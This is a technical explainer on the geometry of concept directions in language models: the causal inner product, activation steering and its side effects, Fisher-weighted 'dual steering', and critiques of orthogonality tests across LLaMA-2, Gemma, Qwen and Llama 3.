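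The average shift over all the word pairs of a concept Z is α times the causal inner product of W's direction and Z's average difference. This average is zero exactly when the two concept directions are orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. The selectivity in the plots is therefore the orthogonality measurement in different units, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence.

The experiment could still have failed, because the log-odds would have moved the wrong way if the step from "king" to "queen" had pointed away from the average male-to-female step. So it tests whether the token vectors have the assumed geometry, on two word pairs. It cannot test whether the model behaves as if sex and capitalisation were independent, because the result follows from the token vectors by the algebra of the output layer.

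The top-five lists better reflect the model's behaviour because they depend on the whole vocabulary and the context, but their results are less clear-cut. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", steering at a strength of 0.4 made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second, and "monarch" had dropped out of the top five. Steering made the output female but also weakened its connection to royalty.

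### What happens to the other tokens

Steering can change the log-odds between two words exactly as planned while probability moves to other words. *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by Park, Nief and colleagues, makes this criticism of the group's own 2023 experiment, noting that differences between scores are not probabilities.

Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 49 per cent, "mother" 1 per cent and "friend" 50 per cent. A steering vector lowers the score of "father", raises that of "mother" by the same amount and does not change that of "friend". One step divides the weight of "father" by 7 and multiplies that of "mother" by 7, so the three weights become 7, 7 and 50. "Friend" now has 78 per cent of the probability, although its score is the same. A second step of the same size gives weights of 1, 49 and 50, which returns "friend" to 50 per cent.

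In LLaMA-2, the most likely next token after "The prince matured and eventually became the" was "king" at steering strengths 0 and 0.1 and "queen" at 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.2, it was "em", which begins words such as "emperor".

Increasing the strength doesn't simply make the concept stronger, either. As α grows, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at the rate

λ_Wᵀγ(y) − E[λ_Wᵀγ]

where E is the average over the model's current next-token probabilities. This average keeps rising with α, because its own rate of change is a variance. A token gains probability while its λ_Wᵀγ(y) is above the average and loses it once the average has caught up, so the tokens least aligned with the steering direction peak first. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the same bump-shaped curves. Words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than most target words, which leaves a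 useful range of strengths before the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. In the limit, the only survivor is whichever of the 32,000 tokens has the highest λ_Wᵀγ(y), and no theorem guarantees that it is a sensible word.

Steered vectors also soon stop resembling any that a text could produce. LLaMA's final normalisation, with its fixed gains, puts all real context vectors on the surface of one ellipsoid. A straight line that starts on an ellipsoid meets it again at most once, so at almost every strength α, λ(x) + αλ_W is a vector that the network never computes. The output layer still turns this vector into probabilities, but it was never trained on vectors like this.

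These results concern a single next token. To steer a whole answer, a researcher has to intervene at every position, and each token the model generates changes the context vectors that follow. The king-and-queen experiment doesn't test whether text steered this way stays fluent or keeps its meaning.

### Side effects that pass through the whole network

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured off-target effects in a setting where they cannot be derived algebraically. They took 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and built a direction for each from ten pairs of antonyms. They then asked instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters whether they associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. They used 301 words that people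 had rated on the same scales in a survey.

They shifted the vector of a word in the prompt, such as "winter", along one of the scales by 35 per cent of the vector's length, then restored its original length. The shifted vector entered the first layer, so the change had to pass through the entire network before it could affect the answer. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind.

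Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The effects were weaker but still substantial in the two larger models, and Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 models showed similar but looser patterns. This is better evidence than the LLaMA-2 experiment that angles between concepts predict behaviour, because the set-up doesn't guarantee the result. However, Kozlowski and colleagues used Euclidean angles and intervened only along unwhitened directions, so the study doesn't show whether Σ⁻¹ would have reduced the side effects.

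Kozlowski and colleagues found that a word's position along a scale correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, and that whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlaps between scales are meaningful, since people also tend to judge soft things as kind. Their result is compatible with the aims of Park and colleagues, because the overlap between softness and kindness helps predict human associations but needs to be removed to make a text softer without making it kinder.

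### A geometry that depends on the text

The formula Σ⁻¹γ_W has a second justification that does not depend on causal separability. Adding a vector δ to a context vector changes the score of each token y by δᵀγ(y). The variance of these changes, with every token counted once, is δᵀΣδ. Of the vectors δ that change the concept's reading by a given amount δᵀγ_W, the one with the smallest variance satisfies Σδ = μγ_W for some number μ, so it is a multiple of Σ⁻¹γ_W. The 2023 recipe therefore changes the concept's reading with as little variation as possible in the score changes across the vocabulary.

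Counting every token once is questionable as a measure of disturbance, because most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. A common measure of how much a probability distribution has changed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between old and new probabilities. For a small step δ it is approximately

½ δᵀCov[γ | λ]δ

Park, Nief and colleagues replace Σ with the probability-weighted covariance Cov[γ | λ], also called the Fisher information matrix. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the corresponding formula for hidden layers in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The measured divergence was 0.95 to 1.22 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000.

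Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, writes both measures as sums of squared changes in log-odds over pairs of tokens. The vocabulary-wide measure weights all pairs equally, while the Fisher measure weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. If a model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", raising one score and lowering the other changes the prediction a lot. The same change to two very unlikely words barely affects it, but the vocabulary-wide measure treats the two changes as equal.

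How much this matters depends on the direction. In ten open models, Xu altered the final internal vector within the 5 per cent of directions along which the token vectors vary least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but altered the prediction several times as much on average, because the most likely tokens differ a lot in those directions. Along most other directions, the change in prediction per unit of change in the scores was within about a factor of two of that for random changes. Inverting Σ amplifies exactly the directions in which the token vectors vary least, so steering with Σ⁻¹γ_W may take the longest steps where it most underestimates their effect.

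Park, Nief and colleagues recompute Cov[γ | λ] as the context vector moves. In their formulation, each context vector λ has a *dual* coordinate

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ]

the average of all token vectors, weighted by their next-token probabilities. Ideal steering would take probability from "father", give it to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. That moves φ along γ(mother) − γ(father), which is the concept's direction among the token vectors. So the concept direction belongs in φ, where it has the right type, and their method, *dual steering*, adds it there:

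φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ_W

where β_W is a linear probe for the concept. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that this is the least disturbing way to reach a given reading on the probe. The KL divergence from the original distribution, as a function of λ, has the gradient φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the smallest divergence among all vectors with the same value of β_Wᵀλ, the gradient must be perpendicular to that set of vectors, and so parallel to β_W. If the distribution also splits neatly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, the same step changes the second part as little as possible.

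In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", dual steering keeps "friend" at 50 per cent throughout. At the start, when "father" has nearly all of the pair's probability, this requires the score of "friend" to change at almost the same rate as that of "father". By the end, it must change at the same rate as that of "mother". No fixed vector can do both, and a single inner product gives one steering direction for all texts and strengths. The local geometry instead gives a curved path through the space of context vectors.

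The same contrast appears when researchers blend two contexts. Halfway along the straight line between two context vectors, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities at the two ends, which favours tokens that are plausible in both contexts. Park, Nief and colleagues blended "a black dog" and "a white dog" in MetaCLIP-2, the image-and-caption model, and the midpoint gave a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did. The midpoint between the dual coordinates instead gives an average of the two distributions.

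### How the local geometry performs

Park, Nief and colleagues compared dual steering with adding the probe directly to the context vector, which they call Euclidean steering. They steered Gemma-3-4B to change verb forms and switch English to French, and MetaCLIP-2 to change colours, shapes and objects in pictures. They continued each run until the target value of the concept reached a probability of 0.9999 within its pairs. To assess side effects along the way, they measured the total probability of the concept's word pairs, the KL divergence of everything unrelated to the concept, and changes in the ranking of the unrelated alternatives.

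Euclidean and dual steering both reached the target, but dual steering did better on all three measures in the main comparisons. When the researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the Euclidean method temporarily gave the top rank to a picture of a cat with a dog. Dual steering moved the probability directly from pictures of cats to the matching pictures of dogs.

The baseline adds a probe directly to a context vector, which is the mistake the causal inner product was meant to correct, and the experiments don't include the corrected vector, Σ⁻¹γ_W. They show that a text-dependent geometry beats using no special geometry, but not how much it improves on one fixed inner product. Euclidean steering also did well in several cases when the direction came from the difference between two groups of context vectors, which can be added to a context vector without conversion.

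The theorem behind dual steering assumes that a given probe reading always corresponds to the same concept probability, but the researchers found that this does not strictly hold. Their steered vectors tended to have a lower concept probability than real context vectors with the same reading. The method also takes more computation, because each step requires solving a new system of equations. The researchers kept this manageable by using only the 20,000 most likely tokens and an iterative solver.

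*FishBack* (2026) extends the approach to earlier layers by working out how a change there would alter the final probabilities. In tests on three verb-form concepts, it reduced the KL divergence of unrelated outputs by median factors of 1.4 to 6.5 in GPT-2 Small, relative to individual steering baselines with the same change in the concept. The factors were 1.8 to 3.6 at early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

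Recomputing the geometry for every text is often impractical, and some researchers have returned to a fixed matrix while keeping the weighting by probability. Picozzi averages the local matrix over a set of reference prompts. The resulting updates worked on new prompts and changed the model's behaviour on the reference prompts less than Euclidean updates did. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) penalizes disturbance over whole generated sequences, using matrices computed once from the unsteered model. It proves that, for texts of a fixed length, the gradient of this penalty matches that of the true KL divergence to first order in the size of the steering vectors. As the vectors grow, the unsteered model predicts less accurately what the steered model will write.

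## Testing orthogonality in LLaMA, Gemma and later models

Two concepts must each have a direction before the angle between them can be measured, so Park and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B for directions first and then for angles. Both tests use only the output matrix and the word pairs for the 27 concepts, and neither requires running text through the model.

### Whether the pairs agree on a direction

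The first test is a *leave-one-out* test. For each pair in a concept's list, Park and colleagues averaged the differences of the other pairs and scaled the average to length 1 under the causal inner product. They then took the causal inner product of this direction with the omitted pair's difference. The result, the pair's *projection*, measures how far its difference extends along the direction set by the others. For comparison, they projected the differences of 100,000 random word pairs onto each concept's direction.

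Omitting the pair matters because including a vector in an average pulls the average towards it. After whitening, the difference between two random LLaMA-2 tokens is about √(2 · 4,096) ≈ 90 long. If 11 such differences replaced the 11 pairs for male ⇒ female, each would have a projection of about 90/√11 ≈ 27 on their average, although they have nothing in common. If each difference were left out of the average it is projected on, its expected projection would be zero.

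The random baseline has mean 0 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41 for every concept and every model. The difference between the unembedding vectors of two independently drawn tokens has mean 0 and covariance 2Σ, so its projection onto a direction g of length 1 under the causal inner product has variance 2gᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹g = 2.

In the histograms, the projections of the word pairs lay well to the right of those of random pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing ⇒ part, which had 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Park and colleagues set no numerical threshold for this judgment. The count of 26 is also slightly uncertain because their main text calls thing ⇒ part the only exception, while their appendix gives it as an example of several concepts that lack a direction.

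Differences can pass the test without being nearly parallel. Suppose that each of 32 whitened differences combines a shared part of length 20 with a part of length 80 that is unrelated to the other pairs. The leave-one-out projections would average about 16, which is 11 standard deviations above the random baseline. Yet each difference would be about 79 degrees from the estimated direction, and any two would be about 87 degrees apart. The theory requires them all to lie on one ray. Judging how close LLaMA-2 comes to this would also require the lengths of the differences, which a histogram of projections doesn't show.

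The test also doesn't depend on how the words are paired. The average difference equals the mean of the second words minus the mean of the first words, so matching "Austria" with "Paris" and "France" with "Vienna" would give the same direction for country ⇒ capital. A concept can therefore pass because its first words belong to one category and its second words to another. This may be why thing ⇒ part failed, since things and their parts are both mixed collections of nouns. Lee and colleagues also class country ⇒ capital as a part–whole relation, and it passed, so being a part–whole relation doesn't by itself make a concept fail.

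Repeated words can also produce a pass. The list for thing ⇒ colour has 21 pairs, such as "ant" and "black", and English has only about a dozen common colour names, so some pairs almost certainly end in the same word. The cosine between the differences from two random vectors to a third is about 0.5. Two pairs ending in "black" would therefore have aligned differences even in an untrained model, and leaving out one pair at a time doesn't prevent this.

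### The 27-by-27 table

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of the 27 directions and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap, where most were close to zero. They had estimated Σ from the whole vocabulary, without using the word lists, so they had not fitted the inner product to make these concepts orthogonal.

The larger values form blocks. The first ten concepts in the grid involve verbs, and the last four are pairs of languages. Only 51 of the 351 concept pairs, or about 15 per cent, fall within one of these two groups. Within the language block, English ⇒ French has a large inner product with French ⇒ German and French ⇒ Spanish, but is nearly orthogonal to German ⇒ Spanish, which does not involve French.

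Much of this pattern would appear in any model that kept the categories apart. Six of the verb concepts are the six contrasts between four forms: "accept", "accepts", "accepting" and "accepted". If the four forms are equally far from one another, two contrasts that share a form have a cosine of 0.5 in absolute value, and two that share none are orthogonal. Of the 15 pairs of contrasts, 12 would then have large values and 3 would have zeros. For example, "accept" ⇒ "accepts" should be orthogonal to "accepting" ⇒ "accepted".

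Even random token vectors would produce part of the verb block, because the lists of word pairs share words. For example, "accept" is the first word of a pair in both the verb ⇒ third person list, which has 32 pairs, and the verb ⇒ past list, which has 47. If all 32 verbs in the shorter list were also in the longer one, random vectors would give the two concepts a cosine of about 0.41. The similarity between language contrasts is better evidence of learned structure, to the extent that their lists use different French words.

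The heatmap also discards the signs of the inner products, which would have provided an extra check. The inner product of English ⇒ French and French ⇒ German should be negative, because the first ends at French and the second starts there. The inner product of French ⇒ German and French ⇒ Spanish should be positive, because both start at French.

Noise in the estimated directions can also produce near-zero values, making concepts look orthogonal when they aren't. In the example with a shared part of 20 and an unrelated part of 80, an average over 32 pairs has a cosine of 0.82 with the true direction, but an average over 5 pairs has a cosine of only 0.49. If two concepts had a true cosine of 0.5 and each list had 5 pairs, with no words in common between the lists, the measured cosine would be only about 0.12. Five of the 27 concepts have fewer than ten pairs, so their near-zero values are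 weak evidence of orthogonality.

### Plain cosine in LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues also computed the ordinary cosines between the same directions. In LLaMA-2, most pairs of causally separable concepts were already roughly orthogonal, which surprised them. The causal inner product improved on this in two places:

| Concepts in LLaMA-2 | Plain cosine | Causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
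| Frequent ⇒ infrequent and many separable concepts | High | Much smaller |
| English ⇒ French and the two other contrasts that involve French | Low | High |
| English ⇒ French and German ⇒ Spanish | Low | Near zero |

The theory predicts the fall in cosine for frequent ⇒ infrequent, but whitening tends to lower cosines generally. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which examines a test for associations between groups of words, compared 2,000 randomly chosen vectors before and after whitening in each of seven models, from word2vec to GPT-2. Whitening substantially reduced the similarities in all seven, however uneven the vectors were beforehand. A lower cosine between two concepts after whitening may therefore be unrelated to whether they are separable.

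A general shrinkage would have reduced every value, so it doesn't easily explain the rise for English ⇒ French. Whitening increased the overlap where the concepts share a language and left it near zero where they don't. This is the most persuasive part of the LLaMA-2 comparison, although it rests on one concept and two other contrasts.

The difference between the inner products was clearer in Google's first-generation Gemma-2B than in LLaMA-2. In Gemma-2B, the plain cosines did not follow the meanings of the concepts, while the causal inner product again made separable concepts approximately orthogonal. The LLaMA-2 results alone could have suggested that the choice of inner product hardly matters.

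Park and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference but did not test them. One is that initialisation or training spreads LLaMA-2's token vectors evenly, which would make Σ close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the two inner products nearly agree. The other is that Gemma's token vectors may have a meaningful origin, because the model uses one table for input and output.

The conjecture about Gemma is incomplete, because the position of the origin can't alter the cosine between two concepts. A concept direction is an average of differences between token vectors, and moving the origin leaves those differences unchanged. Sharing one table for embedding and unembedding could still matter, because the same token vectors must then serve both the network's first layer and its last, which may make their variance more uneven. The Llama 3 family would allow a fairly direct test,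 because its smaller models share one table and its larger ones do not.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides indirect support for whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions, called features, out of a large set. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it most. When the autoencoder was trained on an unwhitened output matrix, its features were completely different from those of the whitened version and had no coherent meaning that the researchers could see. They judged this by inspecting example words, so the result depends on their interpretation.

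### Eight languages in three newer models

The broadest replication is a June 2026 study by Marinov and colleagues, which covers 28 language contrasts in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. The eight languages are Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) or Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). The study also includes 3 concepts unrelated to language choice, including male ⇒ female.

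In the leave-one-out test, male ⇒ female separated cleanly from random word pairs, and most language contrasts separated partially. Separation was worse for closely related languages and for languages that are probably rare in the training data. For example, the projections for Dutch ⇒ Swedish were weaker but still larger than those for random pairs. So a direction can exist to varying degrees, which a count of passes and failures doesn't show.

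Most contrasts that share no language were nearly orthogonal in the table of inner products. Because whitening alone can produce near-orthogonality, Marinov and colleagues focus on the exceptions, which they say follow known relationships between languages. They support this with heatmaps and examples, but do not correlate the overlaps with a measure of linguistic distance.

The claim implies a specific pattern. Suppose that, after whitening, the vectors of the Germanic languages and those of the Romance languages differ by a common step of length 1, and that each language also has its own part of length 1, at right angles to everything else. The 378 pairs of language contrasts then fall into five groups:

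| Two contrasts | Example | Number of pairs | Absolute cosine with no family step | Absolute cosine with the family step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language shared, both cross families | English ⇒ French, German ⇒ Spanish | 72 | 0 | 0.33 |
| No language shared, at most one crosses | English ⇒ German, French ⇒ Spanish | 138 | 0 | 0 |
| One language shared, both cross | English ⇒ French, English ⇒ Spanish | 48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
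| One language shared, one crosses | English ⇒ German, English ⇒ French | 96 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| One language shared, neither crosses | English ⇒ German, English ⇒ Dutch | 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kinship should therefore increase the overlaps mainly in the first group. If they were larger in the second group, another cause, such as shared spelling, would be more likely.

Whitening makes such a pattern harder to find. If every language had the same number of tokens in the vocabulary, and only language varied along the directions between them, whitening would put all eight languages at equal distances, however closely related they were. Other kinds of variation do overlap with these directions, so some of the family pattern can survive. An overlap between related languages is therefore unlikely to be caused by whitening, but it may reflect surface features more than shared meaning. Marinov and colleagues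 found that contrasts involving German overlap with capitalisation, as in LLaMA-2.

They also looked for cross-language effects by measuring how far the context vectors of Wikipedia passages pointed along each concept direction. In Qwen3-4B, the direction for Italian ⇒ Portuguese partly separated French passages from Spanish ones, although neither language appears in that contrast. Context vectors are not used to compute the directions or Σ, so this result depends less on the word lists than the heatmap does.

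Adding a concept's steering direction at strengths from 0 to 1 moved the log-odds of the target words as expected, but the algebra of the output layer largely guarantees this. When Marinov and colleagues tested steering on generated text, they found limited control that depended heavily on the context and on how words split into tokens. Near-orthogonal language directions were therefore not enough to make a model write reliably in a chosen language.

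The study also covers only languages from two branches of one family, all written in the Latin alphabet. A contrast such as English ⇒ Japanese might have a clearer direction, because the two languages share few tokens, or a less clear one, because fewer Japanese words are single tokens with a one-token English translation.

### Other tests in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and 3, and Qwen

*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the causal inner product to words of more than one token, using Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3. Its words come from Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups words from many languages by meaning. In most of the models, fewer than 1 per cent of these words are single tokens, so the usual tests, which are limited to single-token words, leave out almost the whole database. The paper represents a word as a *frame*, an ordered list of its token vectors, and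 compares two frames by adding up the causal inner products of their first tokens, their second tokens and so on. It represents a concept as the average frame of a group of words with the same meaning.

Random frames had projections close to zero on the concept frames, and words had positive projections on their own concepts. However, the paper's formula computes a concept's frame by averaging over all its words, including the one under test. Four unrelated random vectors each have a cosine of about 0.5 with their average, so small groups of synonyms would give positive values even if their vectors were unrelated. Leaving the tested word out of the average would remove this problem. The experiment also does not test whether separable concepts are orthogonal, since it compares words with their own concepts.

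*Concepts Whisper* finds that concept differences lie more in high-variance directions than random token differences do. It measures this with a version of the Gini coefficient that is positive when a difference lies mostly in those directions and negative when it lies mostly in the others. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and SmolLM2-1.7B, concept pairs averaged about +0.07 and 1,000 random pairs about −0.10 (p < 0.0001). Concept directions are therefore not arbitrary differences between tokens, but the score doesn't measure the angles between concepts, so it supports the first test and leaves the second open.

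Kozlowski and colleagues also measured angles between directions, but with the plain cosine. They took the directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, from the embedding matrix, which Gemma models also use as the unembedding matrix. In Gemma-3-12B, many pairs of scales had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Across pairs of scales, the cosines had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings of 301 words on those scales.

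Kozlowski and colleagues scored the 301 words on all 28 scales and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance. If the scales were uncorrelated, three dimensions would account for about 11 per cent. The first dimension was close to good–bad in all three Gemma-3 models, and Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models showed similar patterns.

This counts against orthogonality only if the scales are causally separable. Something can be soft and cruel, so in one sense kindness and softness vary freely. But the formal definition requires four words that differ only in these two respects, and such words are hard to name. If the scales are separable, the plain cosine gives the wrong geometry for them. Kozlowski and colleagues do not report the cosines between scales after whitening, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether Σ⁻¹ would make kind–cruel and soft–hard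 orthogonal in Gemma-3.

### What a good test reports

A heatmap summarizes several hundred cosines poorly because readers must judge by colour whether a value is 0.02 or 0.10. Researchers should report the signed values, or at least their median and spread, separately for pairs they expect to be orthogonal and pairs they expect to overlap.

They need to make that division before computing anything. For each pair of concepts, they can try to find a word for each of the four combinations of values. Pairs with four good words form the separable group, and pairs that exclude each other, such as two contrasts that both start from English, form the overlapping group. Pairs such as country ⇒ capital and pronoun ⇒ possessive, for which no four words exist, belong in neither. The overlapping group is needed because a method that gives small cosines for every pair would pass any test that used only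 separable pairs.

Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a claim about linear representation can be proved wrong only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. For the output layer, the data are the word lists, so researchers should publish them along with any rule for dropping pairs. They should also report how stable each direction is, for example by splitting a concept's list in half, computing a direction from each half and giving the cosine between the two. If this cosine is low, a small cosine with another concept is weak evidence that the two concepts are orthogonal.

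The last requirement is a *matched null*, the result of the same procedure on material without the structure in question. A random pair of LLaMA-2 vocabulary items may include a word fragment, a piece of code or a Cyrillic letter, whereas the concept lists contain mostly common whole words. Random pairs of whole words with similar frequencies would be a fairer comparison for the leave-one-out test. A stricter comparison would keep the concept words but shuffle how they are paired. The average difference would stay the same, but if the relation holds word by word, the correct pairs should have shorter and more nearly parallel differences than the shuffled ones. Lee and colleagues cite a similar test by Guo and others, which compares how well vectors align with attributes such as gender and age before and after randomly reassigning the attributes.

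For the angles, the null should use the same Σ and random lists with the same number of pairs and pattern of repeated words as the real ones. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so separable concepts can at best match this null. The test is informative if overlapping concepts are less orthogonal than the null and separable ones are not, provided the separable concepts' directions are stable enough to reveal an overlap. Even then, as Lee and colleagues point out, rejecting a null hypothesis shows only that the vectors don't fit that particular description of randomness.

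## How much orthogonality arises by chance

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so near-zero cosines between concepts are weak evidence unless unrelated directions give clearly different cosines. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost everything almost orthogonal, and that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They support the argument with tests on emotion words and nonsense categories. Their main target is the extension to categories and hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), but the objection also applies to the 2023 experiments,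 which use the same whitening.

### Two random directions

Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the cosine between two random unit vectors, so we can assume that one of them is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

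The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B (d = 4,096) and 0.022 for Gemma-2B (d = 2,048). The 27 concepts of Park and colleagues form 351 pairs, and the largest of 351 random cosines would typically be about 0.05 in absolute value for LLaMA-2 and 0.07 for Gemma-2B. Averaging over a list of word pairs doesn't change these figures, because an average of random differences is also a random direction.

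On a heatmap, random cosines this small would look the same as exact zeros. Each concept has an inner product of 1 with itself, so a colour scale that covers the whole table runs from 0 to 1. With 256 shades, 0.016 is four shades away from zero.

Printing the numbers is of limited help because estimated directions contain noise. Suppose two concepts in LLaMA-2 are exactly orthogonal, and each is estimated from 32 pairs, with no words in common and the same noise as in the earlier example (a shared part of 20 and an unrelated part of 80). Their measured cosine would have a standard deviation of 0.012, compared with 0.016 for random directions. Golechha and colleagues argue that the cosines between separable concepts would need to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to show more orthogonality than chance. With the noise assumed here, even a perfect causal inner product would need about 100 pairs per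 concept to bring the standard deviation down to half the value for random directions.

The theory predicts that the directions for separable concepts are at right angles, and the experiments found that they are. But if arbitrary directions are equally close to right angles, this finding is not evidence for the theory, though the claim about separable concepts could still be true.

### Unrelated tokens under Σ⁻¹

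Whitening brings unrelated tokens down to the chance level. Under any inner product, the token vectors have d uncorrelated directions, with variances s₁, …, s_d. For two random tokens, the average squared inner product is s₁² + … + s_d², and the average squared length is s₁ + … + s_d. A typical cosine is therefore about

√(s₁² + … + s_d²) / (s₁ + … + s_d)

The typical cosine between random tokens is smallest, at 1/√d, when the variance is the same in every direction. Whitening makes the variances equal, so Σ⁻¹ and its multiples give the smallest typical cosine of any inner product. If a single direction held a tenth of the total variance, the typical cosine would be at least 0.1.

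Park and colleagues derived Σ⁻¹ from assumptions about concepts, but the same matrix minimises the overlap between random tokens without those assumptions. This matters most for Gemma-2B, where the plain cosine and the causal inner product differed most. Uneven variance could have produced the high plain cosines there, and whitening would have lowered them even for meaningless word lists.

### A vocabulary of d + 1 tokens

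The effect is strongest when the vocabulary has d + 1 tokens, the smallest number for which Σ has an inverse. Let X be the table of token vectors after subtracting their mean, with one row for each of the V tokens. Because Σ = XᵀX/V, the inner products of all the tokens with one another under Σ⁻¹ form the table

XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ = V·X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ projects any list of V numbers onto the space that the columns of X span. Each column sums to zero because the mean has been subtracted. When V = d + 1, the lists that sum to zero form a space of d dimensions, so the d independent columns of X span all of it. The projection then subtracts a list's average from each of its entries, and it is the same for every such X.

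Every token now has an inner product of d with itself and −1 with every other token. So the tokens are all equally far apart and form a *regular simplex*, which is an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a regular tetrahedron in three. Neither training nor the meanings of the words affect this arrangement.

The angles between differences follow directly:

- Two differences with no word in common are exactly orthogonal.
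- Two differences with the same first word, or the same second word, have a cosine of 0.5.
- If one difference ends at the word where the other starts, their cosine is −0.5.

The three-word example with "king", "queen" and "roi" in two dimensions was a case of this. Any three words that don't lie on one line would give the same 60-degree angle that it gave between sex and language, although the angle looked like the result of a missing word, "reine".

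*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for networks that learn from whitened data. With at most d data points, whitening turns the matrix of the points' inner products into the identity matrix, whatever the data. The paper does not subtract the mean, so the points end up exactly at right angles instead of forming a simplex. If the whitening includes both the training and the test data, a network with a fully connected first layer and suitably random initial weights can't generalise at all.

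### Words that occur in two lists

For whole lists of word pairs, the simplex gives a cosine that depends only on which words the lists share. Let the two lists have n₁ and n₂ pairs, with no word repeated within a list. Let f be the number of first words they have in common, s the number of second words they have in common, and c the number of words that come first in one list and second in the other. The cosine of the two average differences is

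(f + s − c) / (2√(n₁n₂))

Applied to the lists for LLaMA-2, this gives large values in the same places as the blocks in the heatmap:

| Two concepts | Pairs in each list | Cosine if the words recur as often as possible | Cosine if half as many recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb ⇒ "-ing" form, verb ⇒ past | 31 and 47 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| French ⇒ German, French ⇒ Spanish | 35 and 35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| English ⇒ French, French ⇒ German | 46 and 35 | −0.44 | −0.22 |
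| English ⇒ French, German ⇒ Spanish | 46 and 22 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that no spelling occurs in both lists. The heatmap would not show the minus signs in the third row.

Meaningful directions would give the same pattern, because contrasts that share a verb form also have a cosine of 0.5 if the forms are equally far apart. The measurement therefore can't distinguish learned structure from meaningless vectors when both lists use the same verbs.

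A control experiment can separate the two explanations by estimating verb ⇒ "-ing" form from its 31 verbs and verb ⇒ past from the 16 or more verbs that are only in the longer list. Meaningless vectors would then give a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. If the true cosine is 0.5, and the differences have the shared part of 20 and unrelated part of 80 from the earlier example, the measured cosine would be about 0.29. Even these short lists would therefore be enough to tell the explanations apart. Until someone runs such a test, the calculation is a reason to doubt the blocks as evidence but does not refute them.

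Shared words also don't easily explain why English ⇒ French overlapped with the other French contrasts only under Σ⁻¹. Shared French words should raise the plain cosine too. They might not if the French token vectors are much shorter than the English ones, because the English words would then dominate the differences, but the vector lengths would need checking.

The same problem can affect contrasts that have no language in common, and it may contribute to the overlaps that Marinov and colleagues attribute to linguistic similarity. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so a single token could be the second word in pairs for both English ⇒ Spanish and German ⇒ Portuguese. If two lists of 40 pairs shared 10 second words, random token vectors would give a cosine of 0.125, about eight times the chance spread in a model of width 4,096. Related languages share more spellings,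 so this effect would look like linguistic similarity. Removing every token that occurs in more than one language would show how much of the pattern depends on shared tokens.

### How much room whitening leaves for meaning

LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, far from the limiting case of 4,097 tokens. Wadia and colleagues give a way to measure the difference. For more than d data points, they count the numbers needed to describe everything about the data that a network of the kind they study can use. With n = 32,000 and d = 4,096, their formulas give about 122.7 million numbers before whitening and at most 114.3 million after it. Whitening therefore removes about 7 per cent of them, exactly as many as there are independent entries in Σ. They expect whitening to do minimal harm when n is much larger than d.

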